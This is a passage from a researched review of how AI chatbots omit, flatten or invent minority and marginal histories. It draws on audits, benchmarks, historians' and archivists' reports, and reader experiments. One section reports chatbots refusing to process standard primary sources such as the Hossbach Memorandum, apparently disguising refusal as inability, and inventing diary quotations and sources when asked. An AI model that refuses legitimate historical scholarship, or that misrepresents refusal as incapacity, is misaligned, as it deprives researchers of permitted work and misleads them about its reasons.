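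All three chatbots acknowledged Nordic colonialism, and they generally mentioned the colonisation of Sápmi and Greenland, the forced assimilation of the Sámi and the taking of land. But most answers were short lists of the states, churches and mining companies responsible, with little about how the Sámi saw colonisation. ChatGPT added that Nordic colonial influence had been "relatively limited" compared with that of other European powers. Only DeepSeek mentioned groups that had resisted.

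The wording of the question explains part of this, since Pelevina and Mervaala asked for "the most central colonialist actors" and a list of colonisers is a reasonable reply. Their evidence is stronger on broader subjects. Answers about NATO included Indigenous concerns about land and culture when the question named Indigenous peoples, but those concerns were almost entirely absent when questions about NATO or the oil industry did not name them. The models could produce this material but seldom did so unprompted, the same gap between latent and accessible diversity that appeared with famous physicists.

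Chatbots can also oversimplify a minority's history while mentioning it. Asked in English about the responsibility of Finland's forest industry, Mistral stated that companies worked closely with the Sámi to ensure fair practices. The answer mentioned the Sámi only as evidence of the industry's good conduct, but it would still count as a success in a tally of how often chatbots mention them.

After the first round, the researchers changed their prompts to bring out competing narratives. This is a suitable way to find examples, but it means the answers are not a fair sample of what Nordic users would see.

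### Captain Cook in Hawaiʻi

Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, give a similar example from Hawaiʻi, where public schools have to teach Hawaiian culture and language. They asked ChatGPT about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. It answered that the Hawaiians had welcomed him at first, that tensions grew and that the visit ended tragically with his death in 1779. This is accurate, but the researchers point out that it omits Cook's attempt to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruling chief of the island, and the venereal diseases and tuberculosis that his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

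"Tensions grew" is the kind of softening that Ortu and colleagues found most often in HistoricalMisinfo. The answer omits the kidnapping, so Cook's death seems to have no particular cause. Zhao and colleagues also show what a better answer would contain, which Liu and colleagues found few papers do. This makes the example unusually clear evidence of erasure, but it is only one answer. The main study consisted of four workshops with 22 teachers on Oʻahu, who discussed misrepresentations they had encountered and designed tools to detect them, so it cannot show how often chatbots give this version of Cook's death.

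### African thinkers and African cities

*Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) examines whether chatbots draw on African scholarship when they discuss Africa. The two South African researchers put four questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026, mostly using free versions. The questions included how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ and how African countries could achieve development. The researchers read the 16 answers themselves, noting what was missing as well as what was included.

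All four chatbots explained the difference between the two worlds mainly through measures such as income, infrastructure and life expectancy. None gave the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment. None mentioned Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or Achille Mbembe, who have challenged the usual idea of development. On aid, the chatbots recommended local ownership and accountability in nearly identical terms. Only one of the 16 answers mentioned the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, a prominent critic of aid, as an example of the debate.

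McKenna and Tshuma found that the chatbots left things out and that different companies' chatbots agreed strongly with each other. The omission was partial, since the answers briefly acknowledged colonialism. The paper does not report how many Western thinkers the chatbots named. If they named hardly any, the missing African names matter less than the missing argument. McKenna and Tshuma accept that the models can write about African thinkers when asked.

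Most of the 112 prompts asked for the rest of a story about a named character. Characters with Black African names tended to come from poor areas and struggle against hardship, and the fathers of some young Black men were dead or missing. Men with Afrikaner names had plans and university places. These stories are fiction about the present, but they reduce people to their hardships, much as a history that covers only their suffering does.

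In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Qadri, Davani and colleagues measured this kind of flattening on a larger scale. They had Google's 2022 model PaLM write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and crowd workers marked the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were in the West, and nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned economic themes most often were also in Africa or Asia. The researchers compare this with Western media coverage that associates Europe with civilisation and Africa with development problems.

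The contrast is between continents, though. Workers marked culture in 21.4 per cent of the descriptions of African cities and economic themes in 20 per cent, so economics did not displace every other subject in them. The study did not report a comparison of how the descriptions treated each city's history.

Qadri and colleagues tested PaLM 2 for omission with prompts such as "I like history. Which city should I visit?" Across 280 answers to seven prompts of this kind, the model never recommended a city in Central, East or West Africa, the Caribbean or Polynesia. Cities in southern Europe appeared in 49 per cent of answers. The European suggestions also lacked variety, as London was the only northern European city suggested.

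A travel tip can name only a few places, and the study does not establish how often a good answer would mention Lagos or Addis Ababa. Liu and colleagues, who examined the paper as part of their work on erasure, had to speculate about what knowledge the models' answers should reflect. The results are cause for concern about the two old models tested, but they are weak evidence about how today's chatbots tell history.

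### World history by region

The broadest test is Hist-LLM, which Hauser and colleagues published in 2024. It draws on the Seshat Global History Databank, a record of what researchers know about past societies. According to the review *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), the test has 36,000 data points on more than 600 polities, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Another review, *LLMs4All* (2025), reports that seven models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families answered between 33.6 and 46 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent.

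Hauser and colleagues found that the more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, though the regional differences were fairly modest. This gives some support to the claim that models handle thinly covered histories worst, but the low scores everywhere suggest a more general weakness with detailed facts. Multiple-choice questions also reveal only errors, not omissions. A model could correctly answer questions about a West African kingdom's institutions and still never mention the kingdom to someone asking about medieval trade.

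Newer tests focus on single countries instead of repeating the worldwide comparison. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, using 10,891 detailed marking criteria. Even the strongest models struggled with complex research questions. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) introduces a test based on Poland's school-leaving examination and cites earlier work in which models did worse on non-English-speaking countries, including France.

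China and France are among the best-documented countries in the world, so a poor score on a people's history does not by itself show that sparse documentation is the cause. An audit has to ask equally difficult questions about well-documented and sparsely documented histories. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that, as of June 2026, nobody had systematically tested step-by-step reasoning models on historical tasks. Hist-LLM's figures are therefore a poor guide to the strongest chatbots of late 2026.

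### Several national canons

Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots from different countries, or the same chatbot in different languages, tell different histories. If they do, the world might have several competing canonical accounts instead of one.

The language of a question clearly affects the answer in some national disputes. When Guey and colleagues asked about rival inventors, using the language of a claimant's country raised the odds that the answer would name that person by about 80 per cent. Answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter, so longer answers do not explain the increase.

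Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, found a similar split. They gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English, and asked for a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 10 and an essay. Answers in all four languages agreed almost perfectly that Romania's wartime government was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. Answers in Hungarian departed sharply from the consensus on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918, as did answers in Russian on whether the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were beyond dispute.

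The answers agreed on well-established crimes and differed on national arguments, as one would hope. But models gave the same yes or no in all four runs in only 75 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the language. Some also reversed their position when they had to give a rating instead. The instructions forbade "It depends", so part of the disagreement may come from forcing models to take a side on questions that historians would answer with qualifications.

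A model's country of origin has a less consistent effect. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) asked models from several countries whether the legacy of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belonged to Korea or China. When forced to choose a country in such questions, the Korean model consistently chose Korea, while the others showed no strong or consistent national preference. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave models American, British, Soviet and Chinese views of the same historical events and found that the models favoured particular national narratives. Simply telling the models to avoid bias had little effect.

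On other questions, rival countries' models give almost the same answer. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports that when asked who had caused the Armenian genocide, ChatGPT and DeepSeek both named the Ottoman Empire under the Committee of Union and Progress, in nearly identical sentences. This is a weak test of national influence, because the study compared only American and Chinese models, and neither country has the stake in the answer that Turkey does.

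DeepSeek's answers about the Nordic countries show that national influence can be uneven. Pelevina and Mervaala found that it sometimes answered questions about NATO with China's official position, occasionally in Chinese, but at other times gave ordinary answers to the same kind of question. It also gave the fullest account of Nordic colonialism. A chatbot might well be more forthcoming about other countries' colonial pasts than about that of its developer's country, but testing this would require asking each model about both.

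Chatbots therefore give different canonical answers in different languages on some national disputes, and a reader who can compare them may benefit. These differences help peoples without a state much less. A Romanian and a Hungarian account of Transylvania can contradict each other and both leave out the Roma who lived there. In the Nordic audit, chatbots from three companies, questioned in three languages, all left out a Sámi view when the question did not mention Indigenous peoples. None of the languages was Sámi, and a question in a Sámi language would run into the same shortage of text that hampered the models in Khmer.

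### Peoples without an audit

None of these audits covers the Santals or Aboriginal Australians, and none focuses on the Roma. Black history gets little more coverage, because McKenna and Tshuma asked about development and not about slavery, segregation or the civil rights movement. The Nordic study covers the Greenlandic Inuit only marginally. Researchers have most closely examined the histories of genocides that have museums, tribunals and specialists, and even those audits leave out some of the victims.

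Most samples are also too small to give a reliable percentage. McKenna and Tshuma had four answers on the difference between the developed and underdeveloped worlds, one from each chatbot. If every chatbot gave Rodney's argument half the time, all four would still leave it out in one test out of 16. The Cambodian figures come from nine questions. Makhortykh and colleagues had many more answers, but they asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so they could not tell a chatbot's usual answer from an unusual one.

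The audits also lack the most informative comparisons. They did not put the same questions to a search engine, and they rarely compared chatbots' answers with people's. *Lost in Historical Time?* describes itself as the first test of Polish history to compare models with the spread of human results. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell whether a chatbot that leaves the Sámi out of Nordic history does worse than a school textbook or a well-read Finn.

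An audit of Santal history would need people who read Santali and know both the rebels' statements and the arguments among historians. They would have to ask "Why did the Santals rebel?" many times without mentioning Thakur, then ask about Thakur directly. They would also have to ask matching questions about a better-known rebellion, such as the Indian rebellion that began in 1857. Ulloa and colleagues could identify the nationalist claims in the Khmer answers because their team included specialists on Cambodia. Graders who did not know the subject would have missed those claims, even with a larger sample.

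## What historians and archivists report

Several historians and archivists have described their experiences with chatbots in their own work. Because they know the documents, they can spot gaps that other users would miss and show step by step how a chatbot loses or distorts a piece of history. Their reports can't establish how often this happens, since historians are more likely to write about a striking failure than an uneventful search, and archivists probably hear more from readers whose chatbots invented a file than from those whose chatbots were right.

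### A diary that is not online

In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes asking chatbots about a document they had almost certainly never encountered. Sand teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University and gives students a paragraph from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old girl, identified in the essay as Setsuko S. She was an evacuee in the countryside who went to school while working in an aircraft factory. Many Japanese schoolchildren kept diaries like hers as homework, but publishers have seldom reprinted them. Her family printed this one privately in 2019, and the English translation is Sand's.

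Setsuko's entry for 20 August 1944 is about Saipan, a Pacific island that American forces had captured more than a month earlier. She had read a newspaper story about Japanese civilians who killed themselves in the last days of the battle. An American journalist had reported the suicides first, and Japanese newspapers then exaggerated them. She ended the entry by vowing to become a woman no weaker than those who had died. Two years later she was working as a nanny for an American family in Tokyo, who helped pay for her college education.

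In 2026, a puzzling misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a model had acquired the translation. Sand asked Gemini Pro, ChatGPT and DeepSeek what Setsuko had said in her diary about Saipan. DeepSeek answered that there were no widely known or verifiable sources on the diary. ChatGPT invented several lines of quotation. Gemini described Setsuko as a typist for a company on Saipan and summarised an invented diary. When Sand asked for sources, ChatGPT and Gemini invented more material.

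Gemini's version began "Now begins our cave life". Sand traced the phrase to the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, which popular online accounts of the battle often quote. The version then described American ships filling the horizon and a change from pride and duty to disillusionment. The real Setsuko never visited Saipan, and her entry expresses no disillusionment.

The question had not mentioned the battle and could have been about a honeymooner after the war, or someone who lived on Saipan under Japanese colonial rule between 1914 and 1944. Sand reasons that the chatbots' answers were about the battle because most English-language references linking Saipan to Japan concern it. On this view, a chatbot uses whatever is popular online to assemble the answer a user is most likely to want, so even its inventions lean towards the standard account. Sand therefore thinks chatbots work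 against primary sources. Setsuko's diary is useful in class because it complicates the usual story of the battle, but Gemini made up a diary based on that story.

Factual error and convergence are different problems, but they occurred together here. Sand reports only a brief test, so it is unknown how many other users would have the same experience. The question also assumed that the diary existed, which may have encouraged invention. An ordinary web search would not have found the diary either, but it would probably have returned pages about the battle, which few readers would have mistaken for Setsuko's own words.

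Sand suspects that invention is fundamental to how these systems work. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar claim in a public notice to users of its archives, warning that generative AI tools "cannot indicate that no information exists" (quoted in Popular Science's *Librarians can’t keep up with bad AI*). DeepSeek's answer is a counterexample to both claims.

People also ask archives for records that chatbots have invented. According to Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren’t Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*, Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimates that chatbots generate about 15 per cent of the reference questions the library receives by email. Her estimate covers only one library and includes sound questions as well as questions about invented records. Falls also suggests that people don't seem to believe librarians who tell them a record does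 not exist.

### Four answers about one book

Waddington (2026), a historian at the University of Leeds, reports a different fault in *The Presence of Absence*. Waddington wanted to know exactly when in 1938 the antisemitic children's book *Der Giftpilz* appeared. The date affects how historians interpret the book, because Germany annexed Austria that March and the Nazis carried out a nationwide pogrom in November.

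ChatGPT first named the book's publisher, Julius Streicher, as its author instead of Ernst Hiemer. After Waddington pointed this out, ChatGPT corrected itself and mentioned a reference to the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Waddington checked the diary and found the entry. In a later session, ChatGPT denied that the diary mentioned the book. In another, it linked to a supposedly scholarly resource that turned out to be a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to Streicher as a martyr.

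ChatGPT gave one person contradictory answers, which is inconsistency rather than convergence. Most of the variation in its answers was error, so it would not count as epistemic diversity.

Inconsistency can still hide rare facts. The reference appeared in one session but not in a later one, so finding it depended partly on luck. Someone who asked only in the later session would have believed that Goebbels never mentioned the book. Waddington noticed the problem from long familiarity with the subject, which a student would lack.

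Waddington calls this fault "epistemic instability" and distinguishes it from "structural absence", which is much closer to narrowing. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous methods, although mainstream environmental research documents them extensively. A newer model did the same in March 2026. The models supplied the missing material when asked why they had omitted it. The Nordic audit found the same pattern with Sámi concerns, which chatbots could discuss but seldom raised.

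After a second challenge, one model replied that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework". This is weak evidence of the cause, because Waddington also found that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. ChatGPT, for example, once refused to draw a German soldier from 1940 but drew one from 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The reason it gave was that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology.

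Some chatbots would not work with primary sources. One replied that it was unable to help with the Hossbach Memorandum, a standard text in undergraduate teaching that records a 1937 meeting at which Hitler discussed plans for war. On another occasion, a chatbot identified the title and date of a 1939 record of Hitler's conference with his commanders, but then replied that it could not process the document. Waddington interprets these replies as refusals disguised as inability. Outside observers cannot easily rule out a technical fault, but a safety rule that blocks such documents would make it harder to study Nazi crimes from the perpetrators' own records.

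### Assistants built on archives

A chatbot is less likely to invent records if it has an archive's documents to work from. In 2025 Finn and Khosrowi examined AI assistants that archives build to use their own documents. These assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions from the holdings that staff have digitised and indexed, and they cite the documents. The European Parliament's archives offer Archibot, which runs on Claude. The National Library of Luxembourg has a similar assistant, and the US National Archives has piloted one.

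Such an assistant can cite real documents without showing how little of the archive it used. Finn and Khosrowi report that Archibot answers from at most ten documents, selected from 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million available. On these figures, 95 per cent of the files cannot contribute to any answer. The archive also holds only what its institution chose to keep, and digitisation projects often pass over marginalised groups.

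Suppose an archive built an assistant on Western Australian police files and someone asked it about Sturt Creek. It might accurately report that no document mentions a massacre, and cite the police diary as evidence of what officers did. If it didn't mention that four days are missing from the diary, or that the files contain only what the police recorded, the user could take the lack of a record as evidence that nothing happened.

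Finn and Khosrowi argue that archives encourage this mistake by blurring the difference between finding documents and interpreting them. The European Parliament invites the public to "Ask the EP Archives" and suggests questions such as what the Maastricht Treaty was. One person on LinkedIn welcomed Archibot as a source of history that was "not filtered, not opinionated". But people decided which documents to preserve and scan, the retrieval program ranked them, and the model selected what to include in its summary.

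These assistants can find documents that share a theme but no keyword, which an ordinary catalogue search would miss. Some answers include a warning about possible bias in the documents or a statement that they rely only on those documents. Finn and Khosrowi want archives to state prominently which documents an assistant can use, and to call its output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. They base their case on the tools' design, the way institutions advertise them and a few public comments. This evidence shows how an assistant could mislead users, but not how many users are misled.

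### Chatbots that pose as historical figures

Museums and schools also use "histobots", chatbots that speak as people from the past. *(A)I CAN’T SEE HER* argues that histobots remove these people's political agency and make their voices sound alike. The paper draws on its author's experience of building a histobot of Hedy Lamarr, an Austrian-American actress and inventor whose parents were Jewish.

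The Lamarr chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and followed 64 instructions about Lamarr's life and manner of speaking. According to one instruction, her parents had opposed her first marriage because her husband, an arms manufacturer, had connections to Mussolini and Hitler. In conversation, the chatbot mentioned only "a difficult marriage". When a user asked about her heritage, it described it as "one of culture and resilience". It avoided antisemitism, Nazism and her Jewish ancestry unless the user asked very precisely.

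The chatbot gave a vague answer even though its instructions contained the history behind the marriage. Giving chatbots more documents may therefore not be enough to widen their answers. A model given the Santal leaders' statements could still reduce them to a remark about faith and courage.

Developers' efforts to avoid offence may be part of the cause. A chatbot of Anne Frank on the education platform SchoolAI avoided holding the Nazis responsible for her death and suggested learning from the past instead of focusing on blame. *(A)I CAN'T SEE HER* also finds political agency missing from histobots of the abolitionist Harriet Tubman and the transgender activist Marsha P. Johnson. These are one researcher's readings of chosen examples, and the Lamarr chatbot, which dates from 2024, had no archival documents. A stronger test would remove the names from many histobots' replies and ask readers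 to match each reply to a person. If readers did no better than chance with the replies but could match passages from the people's own writings, the histobots would have lost what made those people distinct.

Training a model only on old texts does not solve the problem. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) examines talkie, a chatbot trained on English-language publications from before 1930 and advertised as "an LM from 1930". Such a model should produce fewer modern platitudes, but Active History points out that talkie's sources, like most Western archives, probably come mainly from white, male and elite writers, and that digitisation filters out still more voices. A Santal villager of the 1850s would be almost absent from talkie's version of the past.

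### Records that AI helps to open

Waddington, who got four unreliable answers about *Der Giftpilz*, also had some of the best results. In two and a half years of using AI for research, Waddington built archival databases in days instead of months. AI also turned up Japanese foreign ministry records that Waddington, a specialist in the field, had not known existed. Such leads may be very valuable to a user who can check them, since little is lost when one proves false.

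Archivists have also seen chatbots bring people to neglected material. In *AI for Archival Research?*, McQuirter (2026), the reference archivist at the Hagley Museum and Library, reports that AI searches now lead researchers to collections there that they might not have noticed before. The searches also send people looking for items that do not exist or that staff have not yet processed. McQuirter asks researchers to check what they find against the library's databases.

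AI could do more for minority histories by making documents readable. In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026) describes a project on the registers of the royal prison in colonial Havana, which record the ages, legal status, alleged offences and fates of thousands of prisoners. Many people whom the Spanish empire punished appear in few records other than the state's. The project has four researchers, one in Havana and three in Glasgow, and the registers run to twelve volumes, with tens of thousands of pages of nineteenth-century handwriting. Sanjurjo credits AI transcription with making the work feasible.

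The model reads the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. Its typical error is to leave something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. Omissions are easier to overlook than invented details when someone compares the transcription with the page. The team therefore arranges two independent readings of each page and records its confidence in each piece of information separately. It also distinguishes information read on the page from inferences.

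Sanjurjo notes that the models' biases on Hispanic colonial records remain largely unmeasured. The usual measure of transcription quality, the word error rate, would not be enough:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words on the page

A model that left out only the eight words recording a death on a 400-word page would have an error rate of 2 per cent, which is excellent. A better test would count the deaths, second offences and marginal notes the model missed.

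Independent readings could help to estimate this even without a perfect transcription. Suppose that one reading finds 80 marginal notes, another finds 90, and 72 appear in both. The estimated total is

(80 × 90) / 72 = 100

Together, the readings found 98 different notes, so there are probably about two more that both missed. But this estimate assumes that the readings miss notes independently. If both tend to miss the faintest ones, the number missed by both would be higher, so human readers would still need to check a sample of pages closely.

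A model can also reintroduce the standard account when it interprets what it has transcribed. Sanjurjo's team asked models to write prisoners' biographies, and the models kept producing stories of adversity, striving and redemption, whatever the instructions. The registers more often record reoffending, transfers, fever and release without comment. A database of transcriptions would preserve those differences, but someone who read only the biographies would miss them.

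Language models may draw on familiar history even when transcribing. The transcription platform FromThePage found that Gemini had linked a page to Canada's North-West Rebellion of 1885 without being told the subject, because the page mentioned Batoche, Fish Creek and the words "Rebel" and "Battle". Knowledge of the rebellion could help Gemini decipher a difficult place name, but it could also lead it to replace an unexpected word with one that fits the known story. FromThePage did not report any such replacement.

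Polmanarkivet, a small self-funded archive, uses AI to translate documents for descendants and communities who cannot read them, because it cannot afford professional translation. *Making Hidden Collections Visible* reports that librarians at American University piloted a tool that transcribes and describes digitised material. Even scanned documents are hard to find without such descriptions. All these projects still depend on human work. The Havana registers are available to the model only because the historian Yaimara Izaguirre photographed them page by page, amid power cuts and shortages of food, fuel and medicine.

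### From case reports to systematic evidence

Attempts to collect professionals' experiences have been small. Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, analysed 19 comments that library workers posted in Reddit discussions started by the researchers. Courtney, Farrell and Johnston (2026), in *Archivists in the Loop*, summarise a meeting of thirty archivists, scholars and technologists. One participant said that archives could "now scale previously unclimbable mountains", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Looping Back*. The comments and the meeting help to identify what researchers should measure, but they cannot show how common these experiences are.

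A systematic version of Sand's test would use a set of diaries chosen before anyone questioned a chatbot, including well-known ones, obscure published ones, ones that are not online and some that never existed. Researchers would ask about each diary many times, with and without wording that assumes it exists, and record the model, version, date and settings. Specialists who did not know which chatbot had written an answer would then judge whether it was correct, was an admission of ignorance or contained inventions. They would also note whether the inventions resembled one another, since only this would show that errors converge on a standard story. Running the same questions through a search engine would show what chatbots add to the problem.

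Two of the three chatbots that Sand tried invented a diary, but three answers are too few to estimate the rate of invention precisely. If they were a random sample, the true rate could be between about 9 and 99 per cent. If 200 of 300 independent answers had included an invented diary, the range would narrow to roughly 61 to 72 per cent.

Archives also need to track successes. They could record which requests came from a chatbot and how many of those led to a real item, including items nobody had requested before. Waddington's students already compare chatbots' answers with published scholarship in a nine-week seminar series, and classes at several universities could do the same with a shared set of questions.

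Researchers would have to repeat the tests as models change. In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) argues that GPT-6.2 Astra can increasingly carry out historical research from start to finish, although other historians doubt that the example behind this claim is typical of their work. A system that searches archives and checks its findings might avoid many of the faults described in these reports, or it might produce longer, better-documented answers in which those faults are harder to notice.

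Stories that historians have recently corrected would make good test questions for chatbots. The Discourse's *Revising Cowichan history* reports one about Thomas Quamtany, a man of Haudenosaunee and Chinook ancestry on Vancouver Island. Newspapers and academic publications many times repeated the false story that he lost an arm after a Quw'utsun chief shot him in 1856. Asking chatbots how Quamtany lost his arm would show whether a sound correction can outweigh many repetitions of an error.

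## Experiments and surveys with readers

A narrow answer does little harm if few people read it or if its readers also look elsewhere. In February 2026, 49 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, 42 per cent of all adults said they used chatbots to search for information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). In October, Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reported that about one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT sought information, roughly the same share as for writing.

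People also come across AI answers without opening a chatbot. In August 2026, 59 per cent of American adults said they saw AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45 per cent in 2025. Eddy (2026) cautions in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that people may simply be noticing the summaries more.

None of these figures separates questions about history from the rest. In a British survey in July 2024, about a third of chatbot users had recently asked for help with work or education, which is the closest evidence on schoolwork. News is a much less common use. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15 per cent of American adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, while 65 per cent never do. If people use chatbots for history more as they do for homework than as they do for news, chatbots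 may already have considerable influence on what they learn about the past.

Chatbots have not replaced other sources, however. The web analytics company Similarweb found that 95 per cent of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*).

### Follow-up questions and clicks

Follow-up questions can draw out names and explanations that a first answer leaves out. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 45 countries and territories, 42 per cent of people who used chatbots for news said they asked follow-up questions, and a third asked chatbots to assess how reliable a news source was. But the benefit depends on the question. Someone who reads that debt caused the Santal rebellion and then asks how high the interest rates were will learn more about debt but won't hear of Thakur.

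The same survey asked people in 27 of these places how often they clicked through to original news sources. Four per cent said they always or often did so from chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. These percentages include people who never use the service, and only 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 suggests that around 44 per cent of chatbot users regularly click through, though rounding means the figure could be anywhere from 37 to 53 per cent. The gap between chatbots and search is therefore weak evidence of how careful each group of users is.

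People may also overstate how often they check. In one experiment, the researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun gave roughly 800 people a version of ChatGPT that supplied web links. Only about one in four clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. The researchers assigned these people a topic, whereas the survey covered people who had chosen to use chatbots for news and were often very interested in it. A student assigned an essay on the Santals is probably more like the people in the experiment.

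### A strike, a student protest and four kinds of summary

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI-written history affects readers. Its 1,912 participants matched the American population on several characteristics. Each read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which student groups demanded university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

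The researchers randomly assigned people to read summaries from Wikipedia or one of three versions written by GPT-4o. They told the model to act as a historian and teacher for the default version, and used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions for the other two. All the summaries were factually accurate, so they differed in framing and emphasis.

After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events. They then calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

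| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d | Readers who clearly moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 | No single group |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | Conservatives |

The effect of the default summaries is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. It is also unclear which readers' opinions changed. The effect was statistically significant across all readers, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found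 moderate support for no effect within each group.

The student protesters were demanding that universities teach minority history. Their campaign led to the first departments of Ethnic Studies, which trained scholars and produced books about groups that other departments had neglected. A summary that makes readers more or less sympathetic to such courses could therefore affect support for the institutions that preserve minority histories. Shu and colleagues found similar results when they analysed the two events separately, so the default summary seems to have moved readers towards the students' side, the opposite of what someone worried about the loss of minority histories might expect.

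A reader could finish the summary sympathetic to the protest and in favour of Ethnic Studies, yet know nothing about the histories of the people those departments study. The experiment also measured political lean rather than loss of variety, and its baseline may lean too. It shows that GPT-4o and Wikipedia affected readers differently, but not which was closer to a balanced account.

The result matters for homogenisation because a chatbot may push many readers in the same direction. A thousand people who read different books about the strike would encounter different slants, and some of these would cancel out. Wikipedia carries the same risk as a chatbot, because it also gives all its readers the same article. In supplementary tests, GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, including anti-Black race riots. The experiment with readers covered only two events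 and one model from 2024, and recorded opinions straight after reading.

### Correct beliefs and shallow knowledge

A British trial found no harm to readers' factual beliefs (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere asked 1,147 people to each research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Before and after, they rated how far they agreed with eight true and eight false statements.

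Both the chatbot group and the search group came to agree more with true statements and less with false ones about the topics they had researched. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, research improved beliefs by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

The title's claim of equal effectiveness is slightly stronger than the data support. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The trial therefore found no sign of a difference but could not rule out one larger than 0.05.

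Research also moved both groups towards progressive views by similar amounts. This is compatible with the findings of Shu and colleagues, who compared AI summaries with Wikipedia rather than with open searching, and used different subjects in another country. It suggests that a default answer's lean may matter less when people can ask their own questions. In another trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to persuade users or to support their existing beliefs made no detectable difference to what they believed.

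Melumad and Yun reached a less favourable conclusion in 2025, after seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overviews on the topic of a healthier lifestyle, so that both groups used the same company's service.

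People who learned from AI summaries spent less time on the task and reported learning fewer new things than people who used web links. The advice they then wrote was shorter, contained less original content, and varied less from person to person. Other participants who judged the advice were also less likely to adopt it.

The second experiment, with 1,979 people, helps to explain why. Everyone received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single ChatGPT-style summary, but those who read the summary developed shallower knowledge. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine information themselves. If they are right, a chatbot could narrow what people take away even if its answer includes debt, rents and Thakur.

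In the British trial, Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people agreed with statements that the researchers had written, while in these experiments Melumad and Yun asked people to produce their own account. Someone can recognise that a statement is true without being able to say much about the subject. PsyPost's article about the research, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, makes the same distinction when it advises readers that chatbots are fine for quick factual answers but less helpful on their own for deep knowledge.

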